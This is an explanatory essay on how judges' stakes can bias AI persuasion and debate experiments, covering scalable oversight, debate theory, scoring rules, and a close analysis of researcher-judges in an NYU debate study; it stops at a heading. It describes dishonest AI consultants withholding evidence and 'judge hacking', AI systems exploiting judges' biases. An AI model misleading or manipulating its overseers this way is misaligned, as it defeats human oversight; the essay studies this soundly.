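# Judges with a stake in the outcome of AI persuasion and debate experiments

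## What human judges do in AI persuasion and debate experiments

AI persuasion experiments measure how much a message from an AI system, or a conversation with one, changes people's opinions. AI debate experiments test whether people can find the right answer to a hard question by listening to experts, human or AI, argue for opposite sides. Both depend on a human judge, whose verdict or reported belief is recorded as the result. The judge serves as the measuring instrument, but researchers can't observe the judge's opinion directly and must rely on what the judge chooses to report.

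*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) includes the transcript of a debate about "The Cool War," an old science-fiction story about spies. The judge, who has never read the story, is asked why the Russian agent Pashkov sold small arms to the Cubans and is given two possible answers. Answer A is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans. Answer B is that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. Two debaters, who have the whole story in front of them, will each argue for one answer. Before they begin, the judge enters 50 percent for both.

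The opening statements appear at the same time, because a dishonest debater often takes longer to write and the delay would give them away. Debater A quotes a passage in which two Cuban agents under arrest complain that a fat little Russian framed them. Debater B quotes Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favors any disturbance close to the United States. That sounds like a confession, and the judge moves to 70 percent for B, objecting that A's evidence didn't mention arms. A replies that it did. The judge looks again, agrees, moves to 60 percent for A and asks for proof that Pashkov set the Cubans up. A quotes a passage in which Pashkov takes an invoice he has stolen from the Cubans and drops it on the front seat of a stolen car. A also points out that B's scene comes earlier in the story. B quotes a longer extract from the arms sale but answers neither point. The judge moves to 99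 percent for A and ends the debate, and the screen shows that A was correct.

Michael and colleagues picked this transcript by hand, partly because the debate went well, so it illustrates the task but is not evidence of how often judges succeed. It is also an easy case in one respect, because a reader has no stake in whether the answer about Pashkov's motives is A or B. A judge has a stake when one verdict would leave them better off, whatever the truth. Questions about immigration, or about whether a chatbot has just talked you out of your opinion, do give judges a stake.

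### Persuasion studies

In a persuasion study, the judge is also the person being persuaded. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, read a message or hold a conversation, and then rate the statement again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each conversation lasted two to ten turns. Participants in the treatment group talked with a model instructed to push them toward a particular stance, while the control group had no persuasive conversation.

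Researchers need a control group even when they measure opinions before and after the conversation, because people who answer the same question twice often answer it differently the second time. They may have thought about it, got bored, or picked a number at random the first time. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore define the persuasive effect as the difference between the two groups' average opinions at the end. Suppose both groups start at 45 out of 100, the people who talked with the AI finish at 58, and the control group finishes at 51. The persuasive effect is 7 points, since the other 6 would have happened without the AI.

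A stricter version gives the control group a conversation too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had control participants chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, so that everyone had a text conversation but only the treatment groups had a partner who was trying to persuade them. They measured attitudes as the average of three 0–100 ratings and adjusted each person's second score for the first. They did not tell participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

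The treatment can also last much longer than one sitting. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment on universal basic income that compared people exposed to eight weeks of covert persuasion with a control group and a group that had a single persuasive conversation. Participants still rated their own views, as they do in experiments with a ten-minute chat.

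### Oversight studies, and why anyone proposed debate

Scalable oversight is a set of methods for checking the work of AI systems that know more or can do more than the people checking them. Developers train these systems by having people rate their answers and pushing the systems toward answers that rate well. If the raters can't tell a true answer from one that merely sounds true, training rewards sounding true. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists human failings that can affect training this way, including limited attention, reasoning flaws and "idiosyncratic priors."

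In an oversight experiment, a judge has to find the right answer while knowing less than the experts, who may mislead. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, calls the general method "sandwiching" because the model's ability sits between that of non-experts, who cannot do the task reliably without help, and that of experts, who can. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model, and the experts' knowledge is used to check whether they succeeded.

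Researchers create the gap in knowledge in different ways. Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, hid nothing and relied on the existing gap between laypeople and Claude Opus 4.5 on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge also chose an answer and rated their confidence before reading the debate, so that the researchers could separate the debate's effect from the judge's prior beliefs.

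*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, introduced debate. It sorts tasks by how much a human can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks. Others they can't perform but can recognize when done well, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. In the hard cases, people can't even recognize a good answer, because the flaw in a bad one is too subtle. A second AI could point out the flaw, but the flaw it claims to find might not be real, so something has to point that out too, and so on.

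Their proposal turns this regress into a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents see the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. If both players are good, the judge can decide from this one line of argument without considering every destination or every argument, because each player has an incentive to attack the other's weakest point. This depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," and Irving and colleagues said that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical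 question.

"AI Safety via Debate" supports the idea of debate with a human judge using an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. The analogy replaces the human with a fast algorithm H that answers yes or no. Working alone on a question q, H can settle the class of problems called P, those a computer can solve quickly. If one agent may give H a piece of evidence x, the question becomes whether any x makes H(q, x) "yes." This covers NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. If an opponent may then reply with y, the first agent wins if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) is "yes" for every y. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every." If the number of rounds can grow as a power of the question's length, perfect play settles everything in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most computer scientists believe is far larger.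 So a weak judge can in principle supervise a very strong debater. But the H in the theorem is an algorithm chosen to suit the problem, and it has no preference about who wins.

The first worry that Irving and colleagues list is that human judges may believe whatever they want to hear. Psychologists call this belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits what one already thinks and to neglect its logic. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, the other may only be able to reply with premises that the judge rejects. The theory suggests that debate works when judges' ability is above some threshold, but Irving and colleagues did not know whether humans reach it. They suggested taking majority votes among several judges, giving better judges more weight, changing the instructions, training judges, or finding out which questions people can't judge.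 They also noted that strong debaters would learn to influence the judge's bias, which helps if bias is easier to reduce than to increase and hurts if it isn't.

They also worried that a judge might keep switching to whichever side spoke last, right up to the end. They wrote that this problem, at least, is easy to monitor, because one can ask for the judge's opinion after different statements. The running percentages in the Pashkov debate are an example of this.

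Irving and Amanda Askell later argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that only experiments on people can resolve such uncertainties. The problem remains. Carro and colleagues use the term "judge hacking" for AI systems exploiting a judge's biases, and *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the human mathematically as a source of random answers that may also be systematically wrong, and aims to prove safety despite those errors.

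In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues wanted agents to be free to choose their answers, and even to choose the same one. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, so that someone has to defend the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues recommended assigning sides for testing, because if the honest side beats any liar, honesty is the winning strategy, and an agent that learned to play well would learn to be honest.

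To test whether the second debater adds anything, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for one answer. That answer is right half the time, so a judge who always trusts the consultant does no better than chance. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, with one persuasive source and nobody to contradict it. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge got as much text per round as in a debate.

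The Pashkov question was also run this way, with a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, B. The judge's confidence in each answer stayed at or near 50 percent for most of a long session. When the judge asked what a dishonest debater would quote in favor of A, the consultant mentioned the arrest of the Cubans but left out the invoice in the stolen car. The judge finally gave B a 60 percent chance of being right, remarking that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

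In a gentler variant called open consultancy, the expert picks the answer it will defend. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, prefer this variant because it is closer to ordinary use, where people know the system is right most of the time. In this setup, the judge is tempted to defer to the expert.

### Verdicts, acts and reported changes of mind

These designs produce three kinds of outcome, and they differ in whether anybody except the judge can check them.

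A verdict in an oversight study has a ground truth, a correct answer that the researchers fixed before the experiment, so anyone with the answer key can mark it. The key may contain errors, but it still has the advantage that the judge can't change it. Michael and colleagues, for example, took their key from the people who wrote the reading-comprehension questions, and the debaters found some of those questions arguable. Judges were therefore told to look for the answer the question writer had marked as correct.

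Ground truth also lets researchers score degrees of belief. A proper scoring rule gives a payment or score that is highest on average when the judge reports the probability they really hold. If the rule is strictly proper, any other report scores lower on average.

Michael and colleagues scored judges using log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Without the small penalty for extra rounds, a judge who reports 50 percent scores −1 whichever answer is correct. One who reports 99 percent loses almost nothing if right and about 6.6 points if wrong. Overstating or understating confidence therefore lowers a judge's expected score. For example, a judge who is 70 percent confident in A would average about −0.88 by reporting 70 percent and about −2.0 by reporting 99 percent.

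The second kind of thing judges do is act, for example by signing a petition or donating money. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models urge people to sign real petitions. A participant counted as a signer only after going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, agreeing to receive campaign updates and clicking the button. Participants could also give away part of their bonus, or click a screen up to 100 times to raise three pence a click. In the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues let people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Signatures and payments leave records, so an outsider can in principle confirm that they happened, but the records don't show why. A person might donate because the argument was good, or because keeping the pound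 in front of a team of researchers felt mean.

The main outcome of most persuasion studies is the participant's reported change of mind. An outsider can confirm that the participant moved a slider from 40 to 55, but only the participant can say whether their opinion moved too. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again months after the expert-persuader experiments, which tests whether the answer lasts but still relies on self-report. A proper scoring rule doesn't help either, because it needs an independent fact to compare with the number, and there is none for what someone now thinks about immigration.

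## What counts as a stake, and how it distorts a verdict

A judge has a stake when one verdict brings a reward, in money, standing or self-regard, whether or not that verdict is true. The last condition matters most, because almost every judge gains something from some verdict, if only the pleasure of being right. We can check for a stake by imagining that the correct answer changes from A to B while the rest of the judge's situation stays the same. If all of the reward moves to B, the judge has an interest only in the truth. If part of it stays with A, that part is the stake.

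Suppose a judge earns £2 for a correct verdict. Choosing A over B pays £2 more if A is correct and £2 less if B is, so on average neither answer has an advantage. If the judge also earns 40 pence for any verdict of A, choosing A pays £2.40 more if A is correct and only £1.60 less if B is. The size of the stake is A's average advantage, 40 pence.

Unskilled judges also make mistakes, but they would make the same ones if the 40 pence moved from A to B. The same is true of an ordinary cognitive bias, such as siding with whoever spoke last, even though it has a direction. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, call a bias motivational when it comes from a desire to believe something, because of ego, ideology or a stake in the outcome. A prior belief needs no such desire. Someone who starts at 80 percent for A because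 they have read about the subject would favor A without any reward, and should drop that belief when the evidence against it is strong enough. The belief becomes a stake if dropping it would hurt, as it can with political convictions.

Researchers can separate these causes by assigning stakes at random. If half the judges gain from a verdict for A and half from a verdict for B, the two halves will have roughly the same skills, cognitive biases and prior beliefs, so a systematic difference between their verdicts must come from the stakes.

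### Three hard cases

A judge who earns money for accuracy has no stake, provided that someone else marks the verdict against a ground truth the judge can't influence. But the money doesn't remove a stake the judge already had. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall. The mayor asks the local weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner, about the chance of rain. The mayor can reward the forecaster for accuracy, but the forecaster will still want the mayor to expect rain.

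A judge who enjoys being right is harder to classify. Enjoying a match with the answer key works like a cash bonus for accuracy, but a judge who enjoys having been right all along has a stake in their first answer. The judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues answered once before reading the debate, so they might have had a small, unintended stake of this kind.

The third case is a professional, such as a translator, who grades an AI system that may replace them. A low grade protects the translator's income and the value of a skill that took years to learn. One grader among hundreds has little to gain financially, because a single grade is unlikely to change anything, but the translator's self-regard is at stake even if the grade has no effect. Researchers also shouldn't assume that the stake always lowers the grade, since a translator who hopes to use the system to take on twice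 as much work has a reason to grade it generously.

Professional training does not reliably protect against this. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 working auditors five short cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Some auditors imagined working for the company being audited, and the others imagined working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the others, even though the clients were hypothetical and nobody's job depended on the answers. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

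### Misreporting a belief

A stake can change a result in three ways. Judges may report something they don't believe, read the evidence differently and come to believe something else, or work harder in one experimental condition than in another.

Misreporting is the easiest to model. Suppose a judge believes that A is correct with probability p and reports the probability r. Let the outcome be 1 if A is correct and 0 if it isn't. The researchers pay K(1 − (outcome − r)²), where K is the most the judge can earn for accuracy. This is a proper scoring rule, so a judge without a stake does best by reporting p. But this judge also gains S × r on the side, because someone rewards them for making A look likely. The judge's expected total is

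K[1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²] + S × r.

Raising r slightly changes this total at a rate of 2K(p − r) + S. The total is highest where that rate is zero, which gives

r = p + S/(2K),

capped at 1 because nobody can report more than 100 percent.

If K is £2 and S is 40 pence, the report rises by 0.10, so a judge who believes 60 percent says 70 percent. The exaggeration costs the judge 2 pence of expected accuracy pay and earns 4 pence from the stake. Because the cost grows with the square of the exaggeration, a small exaggeration costs very little, and even a tiny stake moves the report a little. The distortion grows as accuracy pay shrinks. If K is £1, the same 40 pence stake adds 20 percentage points, and if K is 50 pence it adds 40, which moves the judge's report from 60 percent to 100. As K falls to zero, every judge who gains from A reports 100 percent, whatever they believe.

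The side gain can come all at once instead of rising steadily with the report. In Boutilier's example, the mayor rents the hall, which benefits the forecaster, once the chance of rain passes some threshold. Suppose our judge gets the whole 40 pence for any report of at least 50 percent, and K is still £2. A judge who gives A only a 6 percent chance does best by reporting 50 percent, because the lie costs just under 39 pence and earns 40. A judge who gives A a 60 percent chance gets the 40 pence by reporting honestly. The average report might look only mildly inflated even though the judges who doubted A most had told the largest lies.

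Boutilier's solution is to adjust the payment so that accuracy pay and side gain together make a proper scoring rule. In the version with a steady gain, the researchers would subtract S × r from what they pay. They would need to know S, which is hard to estimate when the stake is something like a translator's pride. An approximate figure still helps, and Boutilier derives limits on how far experts will misreport when the principal knows their interests only imperfectly. In our example, a 10-pence error in estimating S would leave a distortion of 2.5 points.

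Self-reports that nobody can score, such as a slider rating in a persuasion study, are the most vulnerable to distortion by a stake, because for them K is zero and a false report costs no money. Most people don't push the slider to the end whenever it suits them, presumably because they dislike lying. That dislike deters false reports as K would, but researchers don't set its strength and usually don't know it. A participant who gains nothing from either answer still has no reason to lie, however small K is.

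### Reading the evidence differently

The model assumes that the stake changes r but not p. If a judge reads the evidence in a way that favors the rewarding answer, p itself changes. The judge then reports an honest belief, and a proper scoring rule rewards them for it.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this with a lawsuit in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), using a design that Autor describes in his lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). A motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000. Two participants, one for each side, receive the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knows the other has them. A Texas judge who read the same pages has set an award of $30,560, which the participants don't know. Each participant guesses the award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and says what a neutral person would consider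 a fair settlement.

The pair then has 30 minutes to settle. The driver's side starts with $10 of real money and pays $1 for every $10,000 of the settlement. Both sides pay more in legal fees the longer they take. If they can't agree, the Texas judge's award sets the payment and both sides pay the largest fees. Some participants learn their side before they read the testimony. The others learn it just before the bargaining begins, after they have read the testimony and made both estimates.

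McAdams (1998), in *Encyclopedia of Law & Economics*, reports that 94 percent of pairs settled when they learned their sides after reading, compared with 72 percent when they learned them before. The two sides' estimates of the award and of a fair settlement differed only among people who had known their side while reading. McAdams also describes a 1993 experiment by the same researchers, in which everyone knew their side from the start. Plaintiffs' guesses at the award averaged $14,527 more than defendants', and their idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher, even though the researchers had promised not to show these numbers to the other side.

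The settlement rates are more informative than the estimates, because people who didn't yet know their side couldn't favor it when estimating. Once bargaining began, both groups had the same money at stake and the same reasons to bluff. They differed in whether they knew their side while reading and estimating, so bluffing alone doesn't explain the 22-point gap in settlement rates. Autor adds that the timing of the assignment no longer seems to matter after controlling for the difference in perceptions. However, the people who learned their side late had also written down a neutral estimate, and writing it down may have restrained them as much as the neutral reading did.

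The effect is probably smaller than the original 22 points. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's side early again reduced settlements, but by much less, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favored a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, partly because how participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the entire drop in settlements.

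People who lean toward their own side seem to believe what they say. Moore and colleagues put participants in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each. After reporting to the buyer or seller, each agent privately gave the experimenter a valuation and earned $3 if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate of $14 million. Sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Agents on a fixed fee also leaned toward their own side, though they earned nothing by doing so. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but they were $4.2 million below the experts. In a second, similar experiment, 57 percent of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25 percent were that close.

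*Role-Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2012) examined how being assigned a side changes the weight people give evidence. Students played interns for the prosecution or the defense in a theft case, sketched a pleading, and then predicted how a real German court had decided. When a correct prediction earned €5, 64 percent of the prosecution's interns and 50 percent of the defense's predicted a conviction. When it earned a one-in-ten chance of €100, the figures were 56 and 40 percent. The students had earlier rated similar evidence in unrelated stories, which gave the researchers a baseline. Both sides mostly lowered their ratings of the evidence against them and barely changed their ratings of the evidence in their favor. The statistical support for the gap in predictions is modest, since the gap with the €5 reward is significant only in a one-sided test and the gap with the chance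 of €100 narrowly misses significance even in that test.

These experiments assign people roles, which can affect their judgment in ways a stake alone would not. Someone who has spent 20 minutes writing a prosecutor's speech may believe it because the arguments are fresh in their mind. Judges in AI experiments don't usually write speeches for a side, so research on paid advice is closer to their situation. Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues found that advisors gave more biased advice when they learned about their own incentive before evaluating the investments than when they learned about it afterwards. Learning early also changed what the advisors believed. The bias persisted when they had only minimal justifications for the advice that paid them and disappeared when they had none, so a stake seems to bias judgment only when there is some ambiguity.

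*Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) reports experiments with more than 9,000 participants, in which 30 percent preferred to limit their ability to distort their beliefs, while over 40 percent preferred to enable it, even at a cost.

If the bias comes from neglecting unwelcome evidence, making people look at that evidence should reduce it. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) used the motorcycle case again and asked half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own side's case. The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and failures to settle fell from 35 percent to 4 percent. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had done nothing, because they expected it in their opponents and not in themselves. When Stark and Milyavsky tried the same exercise with 468 law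 students, it reduced the bias in their predictions of what a judge would award, but not in their opinions of what was fair. Unlike predictions, opinions about fairness and self-reported attitudes have no answer that can prove them wrong.

### Working harder in one condition

A judge who hopes that debate will beat consultancy might reread every quotation and ask for more in debates, but skim and guess in consultancies. They could still weigh what they read fairly, report what they believe, and match the answer key more often in debates. But some of that improvement would come from the judge's extra effort rather than from having a second debater.

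Ground truth gives little protection here, because it can show that a verdict was right but not why. Records of judges' effort help more. Michael and colleagues already had to count rounds for their scoring rule, and a large difference in rounds or reading time between conditions would be a warning sign, though not proof, since a good debate might hold anyone's attention for longer.

Engel and Glöckner recorded how often their students opened each page of evidence. Prosecution and defense interns opened incriminating pages equally often, about 2.1 times each, and differed only slightly on the exonerating ones, so the bias in their predictions didn't come from which pages they opened. But each student played only one role, so nobody had a reason to try harder in one condition than in another. A judge who takes part in both debates and consultancies, and knows which is which, could have such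 a reason.

Judges who can ask questions also affect the evidence. Autor describes a 2003 experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky in which mock detectives questioned suspects about a staged theft. The researchers told some detectives that 80 percent of suspects were guilty and others that 20 percent were. This is a prior belief rather than a stake, although all the detectives also had the goal of getting a confession. Other people who listened to recordings of the interviews judged 40 percent of suspects guilty when the detective had expected guilt and 30 percent when the detective had expected innocence. The difference falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance. If the effect is real, a debate judge who asks one side harder questions could leave a neutral reader with a slanted transcript.

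### When a bias cancels out

Most of these experiments compare two conditions, and a bias that affects both equally doesn't change the difference between them. Suppose judges' true accuracy is 70 percent with debate and 65 percent with consultancy. If extra effort adds 5 points to both, the measured gap is still 5 points. If it adds 5 points only to debate, the measured gap doubles to 10 points, and if it adds them only to consultancy, the gap disappears.

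A judge's stake in a particular answer distorts a comparison between debate and another method less than a stake in one of the methods does. If researchers make answer A correct half the time, a judge who leans toward A will do better on some questions and worse on others, so the lean won't raise overall accuracy. A judge who wants debate to win, however, can raise debate's score whichever answer is correct.

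Control groups in persuasion studies rely on the same cancellation. If everyone in the earlier example overstates their agreement by 3 points, the measured effect is still 7. But if only the people who talked with the AI understate their agreement by 3, because they would rather not admit that a machine persuaded them, the measured effect falls to 4. The control group can't correct for this, because its members didn't talk with the AI and have no such reason to understate their agreement.

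The same stake can distort judges' verdicts by different amounts. In the payment model, a stake that adds 10 points moves a judge from 60 to 70 percent, but it can move a judge who believes 95 percent only to 100, so a true difference of 35 points shrinks to 30. If a stake can sway a judge only when the evidence is open to interpretation, as the research on advisors suggests, judges with the same stake may also lean further in whichever condition leaves the evidence less clear.

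## Researchers who judge their own debate experiments

A judge can want one method to win without caring which answer is right. Researchers who have spent a year building a debate experiment usually hope that debate will work, and some of them also judge the debates. Psychologists use "allegiance" to mean a judge's loyalty to a side, method or hypothesis.

The Pashkov debate comes from an experiment of this kind. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, all employed by New York University at the time, as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years, and six were members of the research team. The paper names all six as authors and lists debating and judging among their contributions. The seventh author, Samuel Bowman, did neither.

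### The experiment and its result

The software concealed who else was in a session until everyone had filled in a feedback form. It released the two debaters' speeches at the same time in every round, as with the opening statements in the Pashkov debate. Judges could judge only one question about each story, because a debate over one question might give away the answer to another. They earned an hourly wage whatever their score, and competed for a place on a leaderboard.

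These precautions guard against leaks but do little about allegiance, because judges could always see whether they were talking to one expert or two. Hiding names probably worked only partially. The feedback form asked participants to guess who else had taken part, and in a group of 19 people who met regularly to discuss their mistakes, some would surely have recognized a colleague's style.

| Who argued | Sessions | Correct verdicts | Average rounds |
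|---|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| One human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| Two AI debaters | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| One AI consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

The 10-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 25. The percentages in the paper's breakdown of mistakes are consistent with 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies. With those counts, one more wrong verdict in a debate would have raised p to about 0.06, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

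When GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the arguments, the gap disappeared.

### Leaving out the researchers

The two most successful judges got all 36 of their human debates right. Both were authors: Julian Michael and a colleague, who mentioned it in an online discussion of the paper. The other judges were right in about 94 of the remaining 118 debates, or 80 percent. Counting only those debates cuts debate's lead over consultancy from 10 points to 6.

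But this test is unfair to debate, because it removes two strong judges from the debate results and leaves them in the consultancy results. Michael wrote in the same discussion that the pair had done comparatively worse in the other settings, but he didn't give figures, and the size of debate's lead depends on them. For example, if the pair judged 20 of the 96 human consultancies and got 18 right, everyone else got 53 out of 76, or 70 percent, and debate keeps its full 10-point lead. If the pair got 12 right, everyone else got 59 out of 76, or 78 percent, and the lead shrinks to 2 points.

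The test is also unfair because it excludes these two judges on the basis of their results. Leaving out the two best performers lowers the average of any group, including one in which nobody has a stake. A better test would leave out all six researchers, whatever they scored, from both debate and consultancy.

Michael and colleagues ran a different check in an appendix. Their statistical model predicts the chance of a correct verdict from the setting, the judge's general skill, and the judge's skill in that particular setting. Judges were still less accurate in human consultancy than in human debate (p = 0.0487). A typical judge's estimated accuracy was about 86 percent in a human debate and 75 percent in a human consultancy.

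The check was needed because the mix of judges changed over time. The team collected debates from February to August 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, and some participants came or went in between. The check suggests that the gap doesn't come from better judges happening to get the debates. But because consultancy started late, participants had already practiced judging human debates for months when they met their first consultant, and the model can't correct for that. This practice could favor debate, just as a stake in the outcome could.

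The model also has no term for being a researcher. If all six researchers did better in debates because they wanted debate to win, part of that improvement would appear in the model's estimate as an advantage of debate itself. A more direct check would be to test whether the gap between debate and consultancy is larger among the six researchers than among the other 13 judges. NYU's archive holds the experiment's records as *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*, and the calculation needs only a code for each judge and a record of which judges were on the team.

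I would not expect a clear answer, though.

The 250 human sessions are too few to compare two groups of judges precisely. Even if the researchers had judged half the sessions, their gap would have to be about 20 points larger than the other judges' gap before anyone could rule out chance.

### What a fixed answer key rules out

Verdicts are scored against a fixed answer key, so a judge who wants debate to win can raise its score only by choosing the correct answer more often. Judges also had little reason to prefer one answer to the other. In 91 percent of debates, they began by giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 percent.

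One way to do that is to try harder. The records contain no sign that judges made less effort in consultancies. They continued human consultancies for an average of 4.0 rounds, compared with 2.7 for human debates, even though each extra round lowered their score. However, a judge can spend four rounds with a consultant without thinking very hard. The team attributed 38 percent of the mistakes in debates and 20 percent of those in consultancies to inattentive judges, or about 6 percent of all human debates and 5 percent of all human consultancies.

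Allegiance could also affect the experts, because the researchers argued as well as judged. A researcher who lies well as a dishonest consultant makes debate look better, because each fooled judge lowers consultancy's score. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40 percent of the time. In its feedback sessions, the group shared tips for consultants, such as telling a judge who asks for evidence for the opposite answer that the story contains none.

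This is not improper, because an incompetent liar would have made consultancy too easy for judges to serve as a worst case. The comparison is unfair only if the same people lied less skillfully in debates. Experts had their own leaderboards, which gave them a reason to try hard in both settings. Comparing how often researchers and students fooled judges in each setting would help test whether they did.

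The sessions with GPT-4 also provide some evidence that allegiance didn't make the judges much more careful in debates. If it had, we would expect debate to have at least a small lead. The judges had the same reason to hope debate would succeed, but they scored 78 percent with debate and 80 percent with consultancy. But no researcher could play the dishonest consultant in these sessions, so the lack of a gap could also mean that human consultants tried especially hard in the other sessions.

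GPT-4's weakness as a liar may be enough to explain the result. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87 percent of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, and only 74 percent of the time if it argued for the right one. It also repeated itself in debates, and better judging can't help much when neither side produces new evidence. About a third of the material it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3 percent for human debaters.

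### Explaining the mistakes

Four authors, all of whom had also debated and judged, labeled the causes of wrong verdicts in the human sessions. They found that the honest debater had failed to use the evidence well in 46 percent of the wrongly judged debates, and that the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52 percent of the wrongly judged consultancies.

The paper's most optimistic argument depends on these labels. The argument is that as AI systems become more skilled, honest debaters should miss less evidence and dishonest consultants should become better at hiding it, so debate's lead should grow when people need it most. But the labels come from readings of 49 transcripts by people who had reason to hope for that conclusion, and there is no answer key to check them against.

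Experts' judgments can shift a lot depending on which side they think hired them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk-assessment scales. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense.

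The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert's score above those of about 80 percent of defense experts if the scores were bell-shaped. The effect was stronger on the scale that left more to the expert's judgment. The researchers assigned the experts to sides, so the difference can't come from prosecutors seeking out harsh experts.

Unlike forensic experts, academics labeling transcripts have no paying client, so the effect may not be the same size for them. But the forensic experts used published scoring rules, which leave less room for interpretation than a question such as whether a debater could have chosen a better quotation. Having a few people outside the team label the transcripts would show how much the explanation depends on who reads them.

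### The argument over the result

habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*, shared the paper on a forum for AI safety research, where one reader soon objected that academic incentives had decided its positive conclusion in advance and that its authors would have called any result promising. The reader thought the result was effectively negative. Only one comparison of accuracy was significant, with a p-value of 0.04, and the paper had tested four settings.

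Michael replied that he sincerely regarded the result as positive and that, if he hadn't, he would have said that in the paper. The team had expected a difference between human debate and human consultancy from the start, and had treated it as the main comparison. They hadn't corrected for multiple comparisons. He would have liked more data, but each human debate took about two hours of people's combined time, and the judges' disadvantage was small, since anyone could read one of the stories in about half an hour.

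Another reader pointed out that some of the same authors had already published negative results. Parrish and colleagues wrote two papers in 2022 whose titles state that single-turn and two-turn debate do not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Bowman co-wrote both, and Vishakh Padmakumar, one of the six researchers who debated and judged in 2023, co-wrote the two-turn paper. Michael was not an author of either.

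This is good evidence that the group would not present just any result as a success. It is weaker evidence about whether the researchers tried harder in debates, since people can do that without noticing, even when they fully intend to report what they find.

The 2023 success came after the 2022 experiments had failed with a different design. In 2022, judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, and each debate ended after one or two turns. In 2023, judges saw only the passages that debaters quoted, could ask questions, and decided when to stop. Michael and colleagues argue that these changes gave debaters more reason to be truthful and judges more reason to listen to them. That is plausible, and it is normal to improve a method after it fails. But a group that keeps redesigning a method until it works will sometimes stop at a lucky result, so a p-value of 0.04 on a later attempt deserves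 a little less confidence than the same p-value on a first attempt.

Michael's co-author suggested, based on the pair's perfect record in 36 debates, that more careful judges could raise debate's accuracy to at least 90 percent. The record is consistent with that explanation, but also with allegiance, since the two may have been so careful partly because they wanted debate to succeed. If both explanations are true, the 84 percent figure combines debate's effect on ordinary judges with its effect on unusually keen ones.

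*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk about the NYU work, presents the result as evidence for using debate on hard tasks once models argue well enough. The speaker also warns that the result came from a single kind of task, and that DeepMind researchers got no positive results when they tried debate on several other kinds with a weaker language model as the judge.

### Hired judges

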